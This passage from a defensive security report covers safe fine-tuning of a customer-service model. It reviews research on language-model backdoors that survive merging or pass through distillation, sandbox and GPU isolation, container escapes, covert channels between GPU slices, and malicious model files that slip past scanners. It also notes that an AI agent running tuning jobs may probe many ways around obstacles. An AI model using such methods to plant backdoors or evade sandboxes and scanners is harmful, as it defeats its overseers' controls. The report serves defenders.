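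That is encouraging for a company that must keep using a suspect base model. But the company can't confirm success, because it can't test for a trigger it doesn't know. Replacing the base model is safer, though the team would have to retrain its adapters.

### Merging models

Teams also combine models. Someone who has one adapter for refund questions and another for a friendly tone can merge them without further training. In the basic method, the merged weights are

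W = W₀ + c₁ΔW₁ + c₂ΔW₂ + …,

where the numbers c set how strongly each adapter's change to the base model counts. If the team merges four adapters with every c at 0.25, a backdoor in one of them enters at a quarter of its original strength.

Such dilution used to provide some protection. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *RogueMerge*, found that existing attacks mostly failed after merging, with backdoors working about 20% of the time. They then designed an attack to survive merging even if the attacker didn't know the victim's merging method or the other models involved. It raised the backdoor success rate to as much as 100%. They tested more than 170 merged models and six merging methods. An accidental fault may still fade in a merge, but a company can't rely on merging to weaken an attack designed to survive it.

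Merging can even create a backdoor that none of the original models had. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which several models behave harmlessly alone but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker had to control all of them, which would rarely happen in practice. Still, the combination of the refund adapter and the friendly one needs its own checks, even if each adapter has already been approved.

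### Training on another model's output

Models often learn from text that other models wrote. In this process, called distillation, the model that writes the text is the teacher and the model that learns from it is the student. If the teacher writes false refund promises, the student will learn to make them, and a careful reader could find them in the data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

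*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat far more often than it did before tuning.

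The effect depends heavily on a shared base model. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a love of owls passed between copies of the same model but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, another company's model. One plausible reason is that the instruction to love owls slightly shifts the probability of everything the teacher writes, including digits. A student with the same weights best imitates those shifts by changing in the same direction as the teacher, which also changes what it says about animals. In a student with different weights, imitating the digits would not have that effect. Researchers still disagree about the details.

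Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was specific to adapters, because in their tests it peaked at middling ranks and was absent under full tuning. But they had used one learning rate for every rank. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instead used the rate at which the trait showed most for each rank, and the peak disappeared. The smallest adapters picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full tuning also passed on the trait strongly. Because the rates were chosen to maximize the trait, these figures are nearer to a worst case than to a typical run.

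Other results show that the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a standard opening instruction during training. The student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with that instruction and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when they used an instruction to bias the teacher. The method also failed for more complex ideas, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans.

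More complex traits can still get through in other ways. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that learned only from its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. These students copied the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry much more information than the tokens it chose. A student that saw only the finished text reached at most 17.0%, and needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. In another experiment, students copied the probabilities of a teacher that cheated at chess, again on number sequences alone. They tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model.

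Using a different base model is not complete protection either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden bias between different model families through ordinary-looking answers, even though they filtered the data. Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the bias in the text itself, which would explain why the transfer didn't need shared weights.

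### An adapter that nobody deploys

Suppose one of the assistant team's 200 adapters loses the weekly comparison because its answers are too long. It is good at inventing realistic customers, though, so an engineer uses it to write 20,000 practice conversations and then deletes the adapter. The team trains next month's release on those conversations. The adapter lasted a day, had no access to anything outside the sandbox, and was not used in any product, so any harm it does must come through that release.

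Ordinary mistakes are the most likely problem. If 2% of the conversations state the refund rules wrongly, the release will learn from 400 bad examples. Any student model will learn these errors, whatever its base model. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of seeing at least one bad example, but will recognise it only if they know the refund rules well enough.

The adapter might also have seen the team's test questions during its own training. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tuned teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, and had them answer unrelated everyday requests. Four student models trained on those answers raised their average score on a GPQA subset from 26.25% to 31.06%. For one student, the researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that hadn't seen the test, and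 the gain disappeared. The subset has only 198 questions, so the average gain is about ten more correct answers, but scores also rose on a second test. The team's release could therefore score higher on the team's tests than its ability warrants, and a search of the 20,000 conversations for copied questions would find none.

An adapter could also pass on a hidden preference, such as favouring one courier. The team's way of working suits subliminal learning because the adapter and the release share a base model, the release is itself a small adapter, and the product probably uses the same opening instruction in training and in service. But Feng and colleagues' teacher models held a single strong bias and wrote all of the training data. An adapter that is only slightly odd would presumably pass on much less.

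Backdoors are the least likely to survive this route. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused only 1.12% of such requests on average, barely more than before training. Students that copied the teachers' probabilities instead refused 57.5% on average and 85.5% at most. The French backdoor did pass through written answers, but it needed 225 times as many examples as the team has. The team can therefore remove much of this risk by keeping only the text of the conversations and not the model's probabilities.

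*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors don't reliably pass to a student that copies probabilities, but that an attacker can build one that does. Mixing the conversations with clean ones isn't a dependable remedy. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor. When they added clean examples of the same task, the same poisoned examples created a reliable one, because the contrast taught the model which feature was the trigger. Someone who judges each conversation separately could miss this.

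Most of these experiments used artificial traits and teacher models that researchers had altered. Dubiński and colleagues say they don't know how much such transfer matters in commercial systems. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the rule that an undeployed model needs no checking. The company should treat the 20,000 conversations as leaving the sandbox, even though the adapter stays inside.

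The team could generate its training data with an adapter that has already passed the release checks, or put this one through those checks first. Either way, it needs at most one extra approval rather than 200. It should also store the adapter's digest with the dataset and keep the adapter file. If the release later misbehaves, the team can find out which model generated its training data and which other models were trained on that data.

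## Isolating the tuning environment

To let the assistant team train 200 adapters a week without asking anyone, the sandbox has to control which identity a run uses, what it can read and write, which addresses it can contact and what hardware it shares with other jobs. The sandbox also needs a single exit where the company can check everything that leaves.

### A separate identity for each job

In ModeLeak, tuning jobs ran under an identity that could read far more of the customer's project than they needed. The assistant company can instead give each job its own identity, with permission only to read that job's inputs and write to its output folder. When the job starts, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) issues a credential, which is secret data that proves the job's identity to other services. The credential expires after an hour, and the scheduler renews it only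 while the job is running, so anyone who later finds a copy in an old log file can't use it.

A short lifetime doesn't make up for broad permissions, so the company should cut the permissions first and then shorten the lifetime.

A job may also be able to use the identity of the machine it runs on. Cloud machines have a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs information about the machine and often credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for sandboxes in its managed container service, describes two types. By default, one cuts jobs off from the machine's metadata and from other Google Cloud services, unless the customer grants roles to the job's own identity. With the other, the customer has to add a network rule to block the metadata address.

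Under this arrangement, engineers can start as many jobs as they want, with any code and settings. They need approval only to give a job a new permission, which should be rare because adapters all need much the same access.

### Read-only inputs and one place to write

A tuning job needs to read the base model, the training program and the example conversations. If it can also change them, one faulty script could damage the data for all 200 adapters, and a malicious one could tamper with the base model. The sandbox should make these inputs read-only and give each job a new, empty output folder so that it can't overwrite another run's adapter. When the job ends, the sandbox deletes the job's temporary files.

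The company can also keep its release test questions in storage that training jobs can't read, so an engineer can't mix them into the training data by accident. A separate job with different permissions can do the scoring.

Storage limits don't protect sensitive information that the job is allowed to read. If the conversations contain card numbers, an adapter may memorise some of them and later repeat them to customers. Curry and Beanish, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, recommend removing or masking personal details before training, and setting permissions on individual storage buckets, datasets and, where necessary, columns. A data pipeline outside the sandbox can make the cleaned copy, so the tuning jobs never have access to the originals.

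Engineers can filter the cleaned conversations, combine them and write new ones without asking permission, saving each result as a new dataset. They have to ask before bringing in more customer data.

### A network with no open way out

Training programs often download software packages and models from public sites while they run. Giving them unrestricted internet access would also let a malicious script send data anywhere. The usual alternative is a mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public packages and models. The network then lets training programs connect only to the mirror and the company's storage.

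The package mirror shouldn't forward arbitrary requests to public sites. A script could hide a card number in the name of a package that doesn't exist, and the mirror would leak the number by looking up that name on a public site. The company can avoid this by having a separate process fill the mirror from a list of approved sources. Engineers can install anything already in the mirror and wait only for additions. Google Cloud warns that the services a sandboxed job can reach, including storage drivers, run outside the sandbox and need their own protection, because an attacker may escape through a flaw in one of them.

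Some traffic may still have to leave, such as progress reports to engineers' screens. A company can limit how much data goes out per day without slowing any work inside. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put such limits on the systems that hold its model weights. The control depends on the size of what the company wants to protect. Suppose the limit is 10 gigabytes a day:

- A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would need 200 days to leave.
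- One of the assistant team's rank-16 adapters takes up about 88 megabytes and would need 13 minutes.
- A list of 100,000 card numbers and names, at 100 bytes each, takes up 10 megabytes and would need less than a minute and a half.

Bandwidth limits therefore suit a company whose main secret is a very large file. The assistant team's base model is public, and its adapters and customer data are small enough to be leaked under almost any workable limit, so blocking connections to unknown destinations matters much more for this team.

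### The attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads machine-learning work across a cluster of machines. It runs any code sent to its job interface. Its developers intended it for protected networks, but many users left the interface open to the internet without a password.

Attackers exploited this on a large scale. The Record reported that the attacks disclosed in 2024 had compromised thousands of servers, some for at least seven months. On some servers, the attackers found database credentials they could use to download complete databases.

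*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave of attacks and counts more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. That total includes some decoys set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers submitted jobs that looked ordinary, then used Ray's own scheduler to run their code on every machine in the cluster, so they didn't need to break into the machines one by one. They mined cryptocurrency on about 60% of the processors, leaving enough for the owners' work that the theft was harder to notice.

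Closing the job interface to outsiders would have prevented the initial entry. If that had failed, blocking outbound traffic would have interrupted most of the later steps, because the attackers downloaded their programs from public code-hosting sites and connected to outside servers to control the machines and collect their earnings. Limiting what each job's identity could access would have made the stolen credentials less useful.

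A newer attack shows that a private network isn't always enough. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another Ray flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to submit jobs to a copy of Ray on the same laptop. The browser was already inside the protected area, so blocking outside machines didn't stop the attack.

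Anyscale, which develops Ray, had fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 in November 2025. The same version introduced token authentication, which makes Ray refuse any job sent without a secret token. But the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail* describes that version as insecure by default, because users had to turn on token authentication themselves. They still had to do so in August 2026, although Anyscale was working to change the default.

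Saglam points out that every machine inside Ray's network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work. The assistant company should therefore keep engineers' laptops outside the boundary and have engineers submit jobs through a service that checks who they are. Engineers would have to log in, but they would not need additional approval.

### Containers, substitute kernels and virtual machines

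Jobs on the same machine need to be kept apart from each other as well as from the outside world. How well this works depends mainly on whether they share a kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

*Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that programs in containers run directly on the host machine's kernel, which gives each a restricted view of the system and a limited share of its resources. A job that exploits a flaw in this shared kernel can take over the host and every other job on it.

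gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the job and the real one. The substitute is an ordinary program without special privileges. It handles most of the job's requests itself and can make only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker would usually have to break through the substitute first, and would then find many of the host kernel's weak points still out of reach.

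A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, the program that manages the simulation, keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. Lightweight virtual machines such as Firecracker and Kata Containers omit or simplify parts of the simulated hardware to start faster. A dedicated machine, which runs only one job or one team's jobs, provides the most thorough isolation.

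Stronger separation adds little to start-up time. In tests for *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which proposes a rival system called Edera, ordinary Docker containers took 0.57 seconds to start, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. Choosing Firecracker over Docker would add about six minutes a week across 200 jobs. Google Cloud puts the fixed overhead of each of its lightweight virtual machines at a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory, which is little compared with what a training job uses.

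The slowdown while a job runs matters more. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025) compared a virtual machine that filled a whole server with a physical server using the same type of processors. Arithmetic ran at almost the same speed, but the virtual machine moved data to and from memory 22% more slowly, at 383 gigabytes a second instead of 490. The two servers were at different sites, so virtualisation may not account for all of the difference.

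Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, measured how much virtualisation slows training. They trained an image-segmentation model, an object detector and a speech recogniser on one to eight GPUs, once on a physical server and once in a virtual machine with the same number of processors and amount of memory. Training was 13% slower on average in the virtual machine. The largest slowdown was 37%, for image segmentation on eight GPUs, because the main processor has to prepare the images before the GPUs can use them, and virtualisation slows that stage.

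If the assistant team lost 13%, the same hardware would finish 177 adapters a week instead of 200. The team's loss may be smaller, since short text conversations need far less preparation than medical images. But Bitchebe and Balmau used V100 GPUs, which were already old, and expected the gap to widen on newer ones. A faster GPU finishes its part sooner, so delays elsewhere take up more of the total time.

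### Why GPUs weaken the barriers

These methods were designed for programs that run on ordinary processors. A job controls a GPU through a driver, which is a large program in the host's kernel. Containers on the same machine share this driver, so a flaw in it can let one job attack the host or other jobs even if the rest of the kernel is sound.

gVisor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, a component inside the sandbox receives the job's requests to the GPU and forwards the permitted ones to the host's driver, with little further checking. It blocks functions that it doesn't support, so flaws in those are out of reach. Flaws in the functions it forwards remain exploitable, which is why gVisor's developers tell users to install driver updates promptly. They describe the effect on speed as negligible for work that mostly uses the GPU, but give no measurements.

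Lightweight virtual machines often can't use GPUs. Firecracker's developers left out GPU support to save memory and start-up time, and Google Cloud's version doesn't offer it either. Both are still useful for jobs that need only an ordinary processor, such as cleaning a dataset or running code that a model has written.

With passthrough, a full virtual machine controls a GPU directly. The virtual machine has its own driver, so a driver flaw exposes only that machine's jobs. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) describes the speed as close to a physical server's but notes that each GPU can serve only one virtual machine. The company pays for the whole GPU even when the job leaves much of it idle. In Bitchebe and Balmau's eight-GPU tests, average use ranged from 18% to 62%.

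Direct control of the GPU also carries a risk, because a GPU can copy data to and from the computer's main memory without involving the main processor. The hardware therefore has to confine the GPU to memory that belongs to its own virtual machine. gVisor adds no protection here, because it doesn't check which areas of memory a job asks the GPU to use.

Large training runs also need fast links between machines. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one machine reads or writes another's memory without going through the other's kernel. This saves time but bypasses software that could inspect or block the traffic. Google Cloud doesn't support RDMA in its gVisor sandbox, though it considers requests for individual features.

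The assistant team does not need these links because its base model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so an adapter run fits on one large GPU. A team that tunes every weight of a much larger model may have to reserve a group of machines for a single job and rely on that group's separation from the rest of the company.

### Three escapes through NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

Many companies use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect containers to the host's driver and GPUs. Part of the toolkit runs with full privileges on the host while handling files or settings from the container. In each of the last three years, a flaw in the toolkit has let attackers abuse those privileges.

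Wiz, a cloud security company, found the first of these vulnerabilities in September 2024. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit checked something before using it, and an attacker could change it between the two steps. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that a malicious container could use this flaw to access the host's files and then run code on the host.

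The 2025 flaw was simpler. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a privileged helper program, which prepares each container before it starts, accepted settings from the container's own files. An attacker could use one of those settings to make the helper load malicious code and take complete control of the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The attack only required someone to start a malicious container, so it could work even on a server that wasn't reachable from the internet. Wiz had already used similar flaws to reach sensitive customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean.

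Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a second gap between checking a resource and using it, in NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.19.0. It may let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's bug report of 1 July, *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026), rates the flaw's severity as high. Version 1.19.1 fixes it.

Updates have fixed all three flaws, but a company can't count on installing each update before somebody exploits the flaw it fixes. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier and recommends adding at least one that is stronger, such as a virtual machine. gVisor might not have stopped the 2025 attack, because the faulty helper ran on the host before the container started. If the container had been inside a virtual machine with its own GPU, the attacker would have gained control of that virtual machine but would still have been separated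 from the physical host.

### Sharing one GPU

Sharing a GPU among jobs reduces the waste of giving each job a whole one. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) compares sharing methods by what happens when a job fails. If jobs take turns, each has its own working state, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs jobs at the same time by merging their working states, so an error in one can crash them all. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into fixed slices, which isolates both jobs and faults.

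An environment that contains crashes can still leak data between jobs. Google Cloud advises customers against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxed jobs, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other.

Even hardware slices can leak information. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The module counts how often the GPU reads each area of the processor's memory and, after 256 reads by default, moves that data into the GPU's own memory. All the slices share one limited set of counters. A program in one slice can use so many counters that it pushes out one belonging to another slice. A program in that second slice can detect this because its data doesn't move when expected. The first program can therefore send the second a one or a zero by choosing whether to push out the counter.

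The researchers used this method to send about 8,500 bits a second between slices, with an error rate of 1.5%. At that speed, copying an 88-megabyte adapter would take 23 hours, and copying the 16-gigabyte base model would take nearly six months. The attacker would need a program in both slices, but an attacker with access to only one could still learn something about the other. Using the counters, the researchers identified with 94% accuracy which of ten programs was running in the other slice. A related method used delays in the shared driver to estimate how much text a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

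NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, arguing that the leak was coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the module's fast internal connection. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require attacker and victim to share NVLink. Their results show that the slices are not fully isolated, though someone who wanted to steal an adapter would probably look for a faster method.

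The leak hardly matters to the assistant team when two of its own training jobs share a GPU, but it would if one slice ran a tuning job while another served customers. The company can avoid both that problem and the crashes by never placing production services and trial runs on the same GPU.

### What the assistant team could use

| Arrangement | Main separation from other jobs | Use of GPUs | Measured cost |
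|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Restricted view of a shared kernel | Through a shared driver | Starts in 0.57 seconds |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | Selected models, through a shared driver | Starts in 0.68 seconds |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Own kernel | None in Firecracker or Google Cloud's version | Starts in 1.9 to 2.4 seconds |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Own kernel and driver | At least one whole GPU | Training 13% slower on average, 37% at worst |
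| Dedicated machine | Separate hardware | Full, including fast links | No virtualisation cost, but idle time |

The team could reserve a few machines for tuning and run each job inside gVisor. A job that escaped would reach the team's other adapters and cleaned conversations, but not production services or payment records. The company would lose some work, which it could repeat, and might lose some confidential files. A job that runs unfamiliar code, such as code bundled with a downloaded model, could run in a virtual machine with its own GPU.

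The main expense is hardware that stands idle when nobody is training. Bitchebe and Balmau quote $32.77 an hour for an Amazon cloud machine with eight A100 GPUs, so leaving one idle for a 48-hour weekend would cost about $1,570. The company can rent the machines as needed, or let other teams use them for trial runs with the same level of access.

Engineers can run their own programs, install packages and crash their jobs on these machines without asking, but they need permission to use a production machine or turn off the sandbox.

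### One exit

To release an adapter, an engineer nominates its file in the sandbox, and a separate transfer service copies it to the model registry only after the required checks have passed. The service has its own identity, the only one allowed to both read from the sandbox and write to the registry. Jobs and engineers cannot write directly to production storage, because that would let them skip the checks by mistake or on purpose.

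The same exit has to handle everything else that leaves, including generated conversations, notebooks and logs. Logs are easy to forget, but they can contain customer data or help an attacker. In the second wave of Ray attacks, the intruders used error messages in the job logs to diagnose and fix their failed programs. The company can let engineers read full logs on a screen inside the sandbox and send only a few agreed numbers outside, such as the training error and the time remaining.

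The team can do most of its work without moving anything out of the sandbox. Engineers can chat with all 200 adapters there, compare their scores, merge them and delete them. If the support department wants to try an adapter, it can log in to a test page in the sandbox and enter invented customer details, so the team doesn't have to send out the adapter's file.

### Declaring inputs and outputs in advance

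Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an execution sandbox in which each job comes with a manifest listing the inputs it will read and the outputs it will produce. The sandbox blocks access to anything else. It also records every input and output, whereas permissions only limit what a job may use.

For one of the 200 adapters, the manifest might list the base model, version 12 of the refund conversations, the current training program and a new output folder. The sandbox blocks the script if it tries to read the payments database, or if it tries to read version 11 of the conversations because an engineer forgot to update a line of code. Version 11 may be safe, but without the block the team would have trained on it and recorded that they used version 12.

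A program can write each manifest from the engineer's settings, and the sandbox can check automatically that every item is on the approved list, so manifests don't have to bring back the 200 reviews. A person needs to review a request only when it includes an input that isn't on the list. The sandbox can't check quality, though, so a declared dataset full of false refund promises will pass.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call this the ideal but acknowledge that it is hard to reach. The records will have gaps unless every team runs all its work in the sandbox. Long training runs are also difficult to sandbox, and engineers add data during a run that nobody can list at the start. The company would have to ban such additions or let engineers amend a manifest as the job runs.

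### Reconstructing the inputs from storage logs

As of April 2024, Google was exploring a less disruptive method for its own models. Its storage systems already log access to data, and a program can search the logs afterwards to work out which files a job read and wrote. Engineers don't have to change their training code, and the logs include files they forgot to mention.

Chaudhuri and colleagues note that such low-level records are often hard to match with particular models and datasets. A log may show that a job read 400 numbered files but not that those files made up version 12 of the refund conversations. It also can't show whether the job trained on a file or only opened it. Giving each run its own job identity helps, because if all 200 runs shared one, the log might not show which run had read which file.

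The more serious limitation is that a log doesn't block anything. If a script copies the payments database, the company finds out only when someone reads the log. Log harvesting can replace the manifest's records but not its restrictions, so narrow storage permissions have to limit what scripts can access.

A company can also build the record-keeping into the software libraries that load datasets and save checkpoints. These records identify datasets by name, which makes them easier to understand than storage logs. But they miss any file that a script opens without the library, and someone writing a malicious script would have reason to bypass it.

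The assistant team can use different methods for different runs. It could combine narrow permissions with storage logs for the 200 trials, then repeat the winning run with a full manifest before asking to release the result. Only one run a week would then need the full manifest, which would hardly delay the others. As with any repeated run, the team would have to test and release the new adapter rather than the original.

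### When AI agents run the tuning

The same boundaries apply when AI agents choose the settings and start the runs, but an agent may try many more ways around an obstacle than an engineer would, and it can change any file or program it has permission to write. The company should therefore keep credentials, access rules, logs and the exit check on systems the agent can't alter. A separate service can hold the credentials and carry out the agent's permitted requests, and the exit check can use tests the agent can neither read nor edit. Grzelak and colleagues recommend giving agents the minimum permissions for each task and regard the sandbox's limits as a firmer safeguard than filtering a model's output. NVIDIA says that adding a GPU to its agent sandbox leaves the file, network and system-call restrictions fully in place, though those restrictions don't fix flaws in the GPU driver. Within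 these limits, an agent can run as many trials as the computing budget allows, but a person should approve any request to widen its access.

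## Opening model files without running hidden code

Every tuning job in the sandbox starts by opening a base model made outside the company. In several common file formats, opening the file can also run a program stored in it, with all the permissions of the job. If the assistant team's base model contained such a program, each of the 200 weekly jobs would run it, and so would the server that answers customers. The company can prevent this by opening the file once, on a machine with nothing to steal or damage, and keeping only the model's weights.

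### How a saved model can contain a program

Most machine-learning engineers work in Python, a programming language with a built-in method for saving objects, called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding a saved object, which may be a single matrix or a complete model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small interpreter inside Python carries out the steps one at a time. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

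Most of the instructions are harmless, such as those that create a number or add an item to a list. But one kind of instruction imports any installed Python function by name, and another calls that function with inputs from the file. To rebuild a weight matrix, an ordinary model file imports the library function that makes matrices, puts the details of the matrix on the stack and calls the function. A malicious file can use the same two instructions to run a function that passes commands to the operating system. It can then build a working model, so the person who opened it may notice nothing.

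Researchers have found model files with hidden code on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Some stole credentials, and others gave an outsider remote control of the computer that opened them.

Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which authors publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered the weights in a safer format, so many users may never have opened the pickle version.

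Newer models use pickle much less. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure covers popular models of any age, so the two figures describe different groups. But Kellas and colleagues found tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. An engineer who checks only the weights could overlook this file.

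### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to share weights without any executable code. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes its layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header is written in JSON, a plain-text format, and lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of each block of weights. The weights fill the rest of the file.

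A program loads the file by reading the header and copying the numbers into memory. The file cannot import or call functions. A malformed header, such as one that gives two blocks overlapping positions, may still crash the program or exhaust its memory, but that is much less serious than letting a stranger run commands.

The format is now well established. Many leading open models use it by default, and in April 2026 it became a project of the PyTorch Foundation, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced. (PyTorch is a widely used library for building and training models.)

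Safetensors leaves out the code that defines how the matrices fit together. A standard library already has this code for common types of model, but the author of an unusual model has to supply it separately, and the user has to decide whether to trust that code.

### Loader scripts and custom layers

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, can download Python files from a model's repository and run them. The user has to allow this with the `trust_remote_code` setting. The files then run with the user's permissions, even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

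Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with custom code, or 1.74% of the total. They also ran several tools that look for malicious model files, which reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. That is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the tools mainly examine the weights files. An attacker who takes over a trusted author's account can also change the code after users have started relying on it.

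A model file can also contain code inside a layer, one of the steps in the model's computation. Keras, another popular library, lets an author write a layer in arbitrary Python, and a saved model can include that code. Keras has a "safe mode" that blocks such layers, and its newer file format describes the model's structure in JSON instead of pickle.

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reported a way they had found around both protections. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-1550. When opening a model, Keras imported the components named in the JSON description without properly checking that they were parts of a model, so an attacker could name an ordinary Python function that runs commands. The attack worked as soon as someone opened the file, even in safe mode.

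Keras 3.9 fixed the flaw by restricting imports to trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found that some of Keras's own functions could turn safe mode off, so Keras tightened the rules again. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for files in its older format, and version 3.11.3 fixed this. Skops, a supposedly secure format for another library, had three comparable flaws, which its developers have since fixed.

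JSON contains only data, but a loader that turns names in the data into function calls can be as dangerous as pickle. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code".

The name "safe mode" may mislead people. In a small study, Digregorio and colleagues showed two versions of a Keras loading command to 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Forty-four worried about hidden code when safe mode was off, but only eight did when it was on.

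### Scanners and lists of forbidden functions

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name. ModelScan compares these functions mainly with a list of forbidden ones. Fickling has a list of permitted functions and reports anything else. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both kinds of list.

Qin and colleagues tested all three on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

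| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | False alarms on harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

False alarms are common because harmless and malicious files may use the same function. For example, Python's built-in `getattr` function, which looks up part of an object by name, is used to rebuild some image-recognition models, but an attacker can also use it to reach something forbidden. Qin and colleagues judged all 21 files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" to be harmless.

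The gaps in coverage are easier to miss. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested ModelScan on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 of them malicious. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 groups (49.6%), all correctly. But it failed to finish on 48 of the malicious groups, so a company that admitted every file that raised no warning would have let all 48 in. ModelScan read a much larger share of Qin and colleagues' collection, which consisted mostly of real models. Either way, the company should refuse a file when the scanner gives no verdict.

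Attackers can also design files to avoid detection. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that every scanner they tested missed 19 of 22 ways of loading pickle data, and that 89% of the risky functions they identified got past the best scanner. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tried seven of the loading examples on three scanners, and none of the scanners could read them.

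A file's name can affect the result of a security scan. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded the same malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under different names. PickleScan flagged it when the name had a usual pickle extension but reported "not a pickle" when it ended in `.json` or `.keras`. The site also labeled two of their working Skops exploits "Safe" overall, because none of its scanners supported that format.

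DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues propose, is designed to infer what a function is for. It follows the pickle instructions without executing the risky ones, then passes the relevant steps to a language model to classify. It scanned all the test files, missed no malicious ones and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones, taking an average of 4.2 seconds per file. But its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker might also put text in the file to mislead the model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that is too little evidence to show that DITTO reliably resists these attacks.

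### Loaders that permit only listed functions

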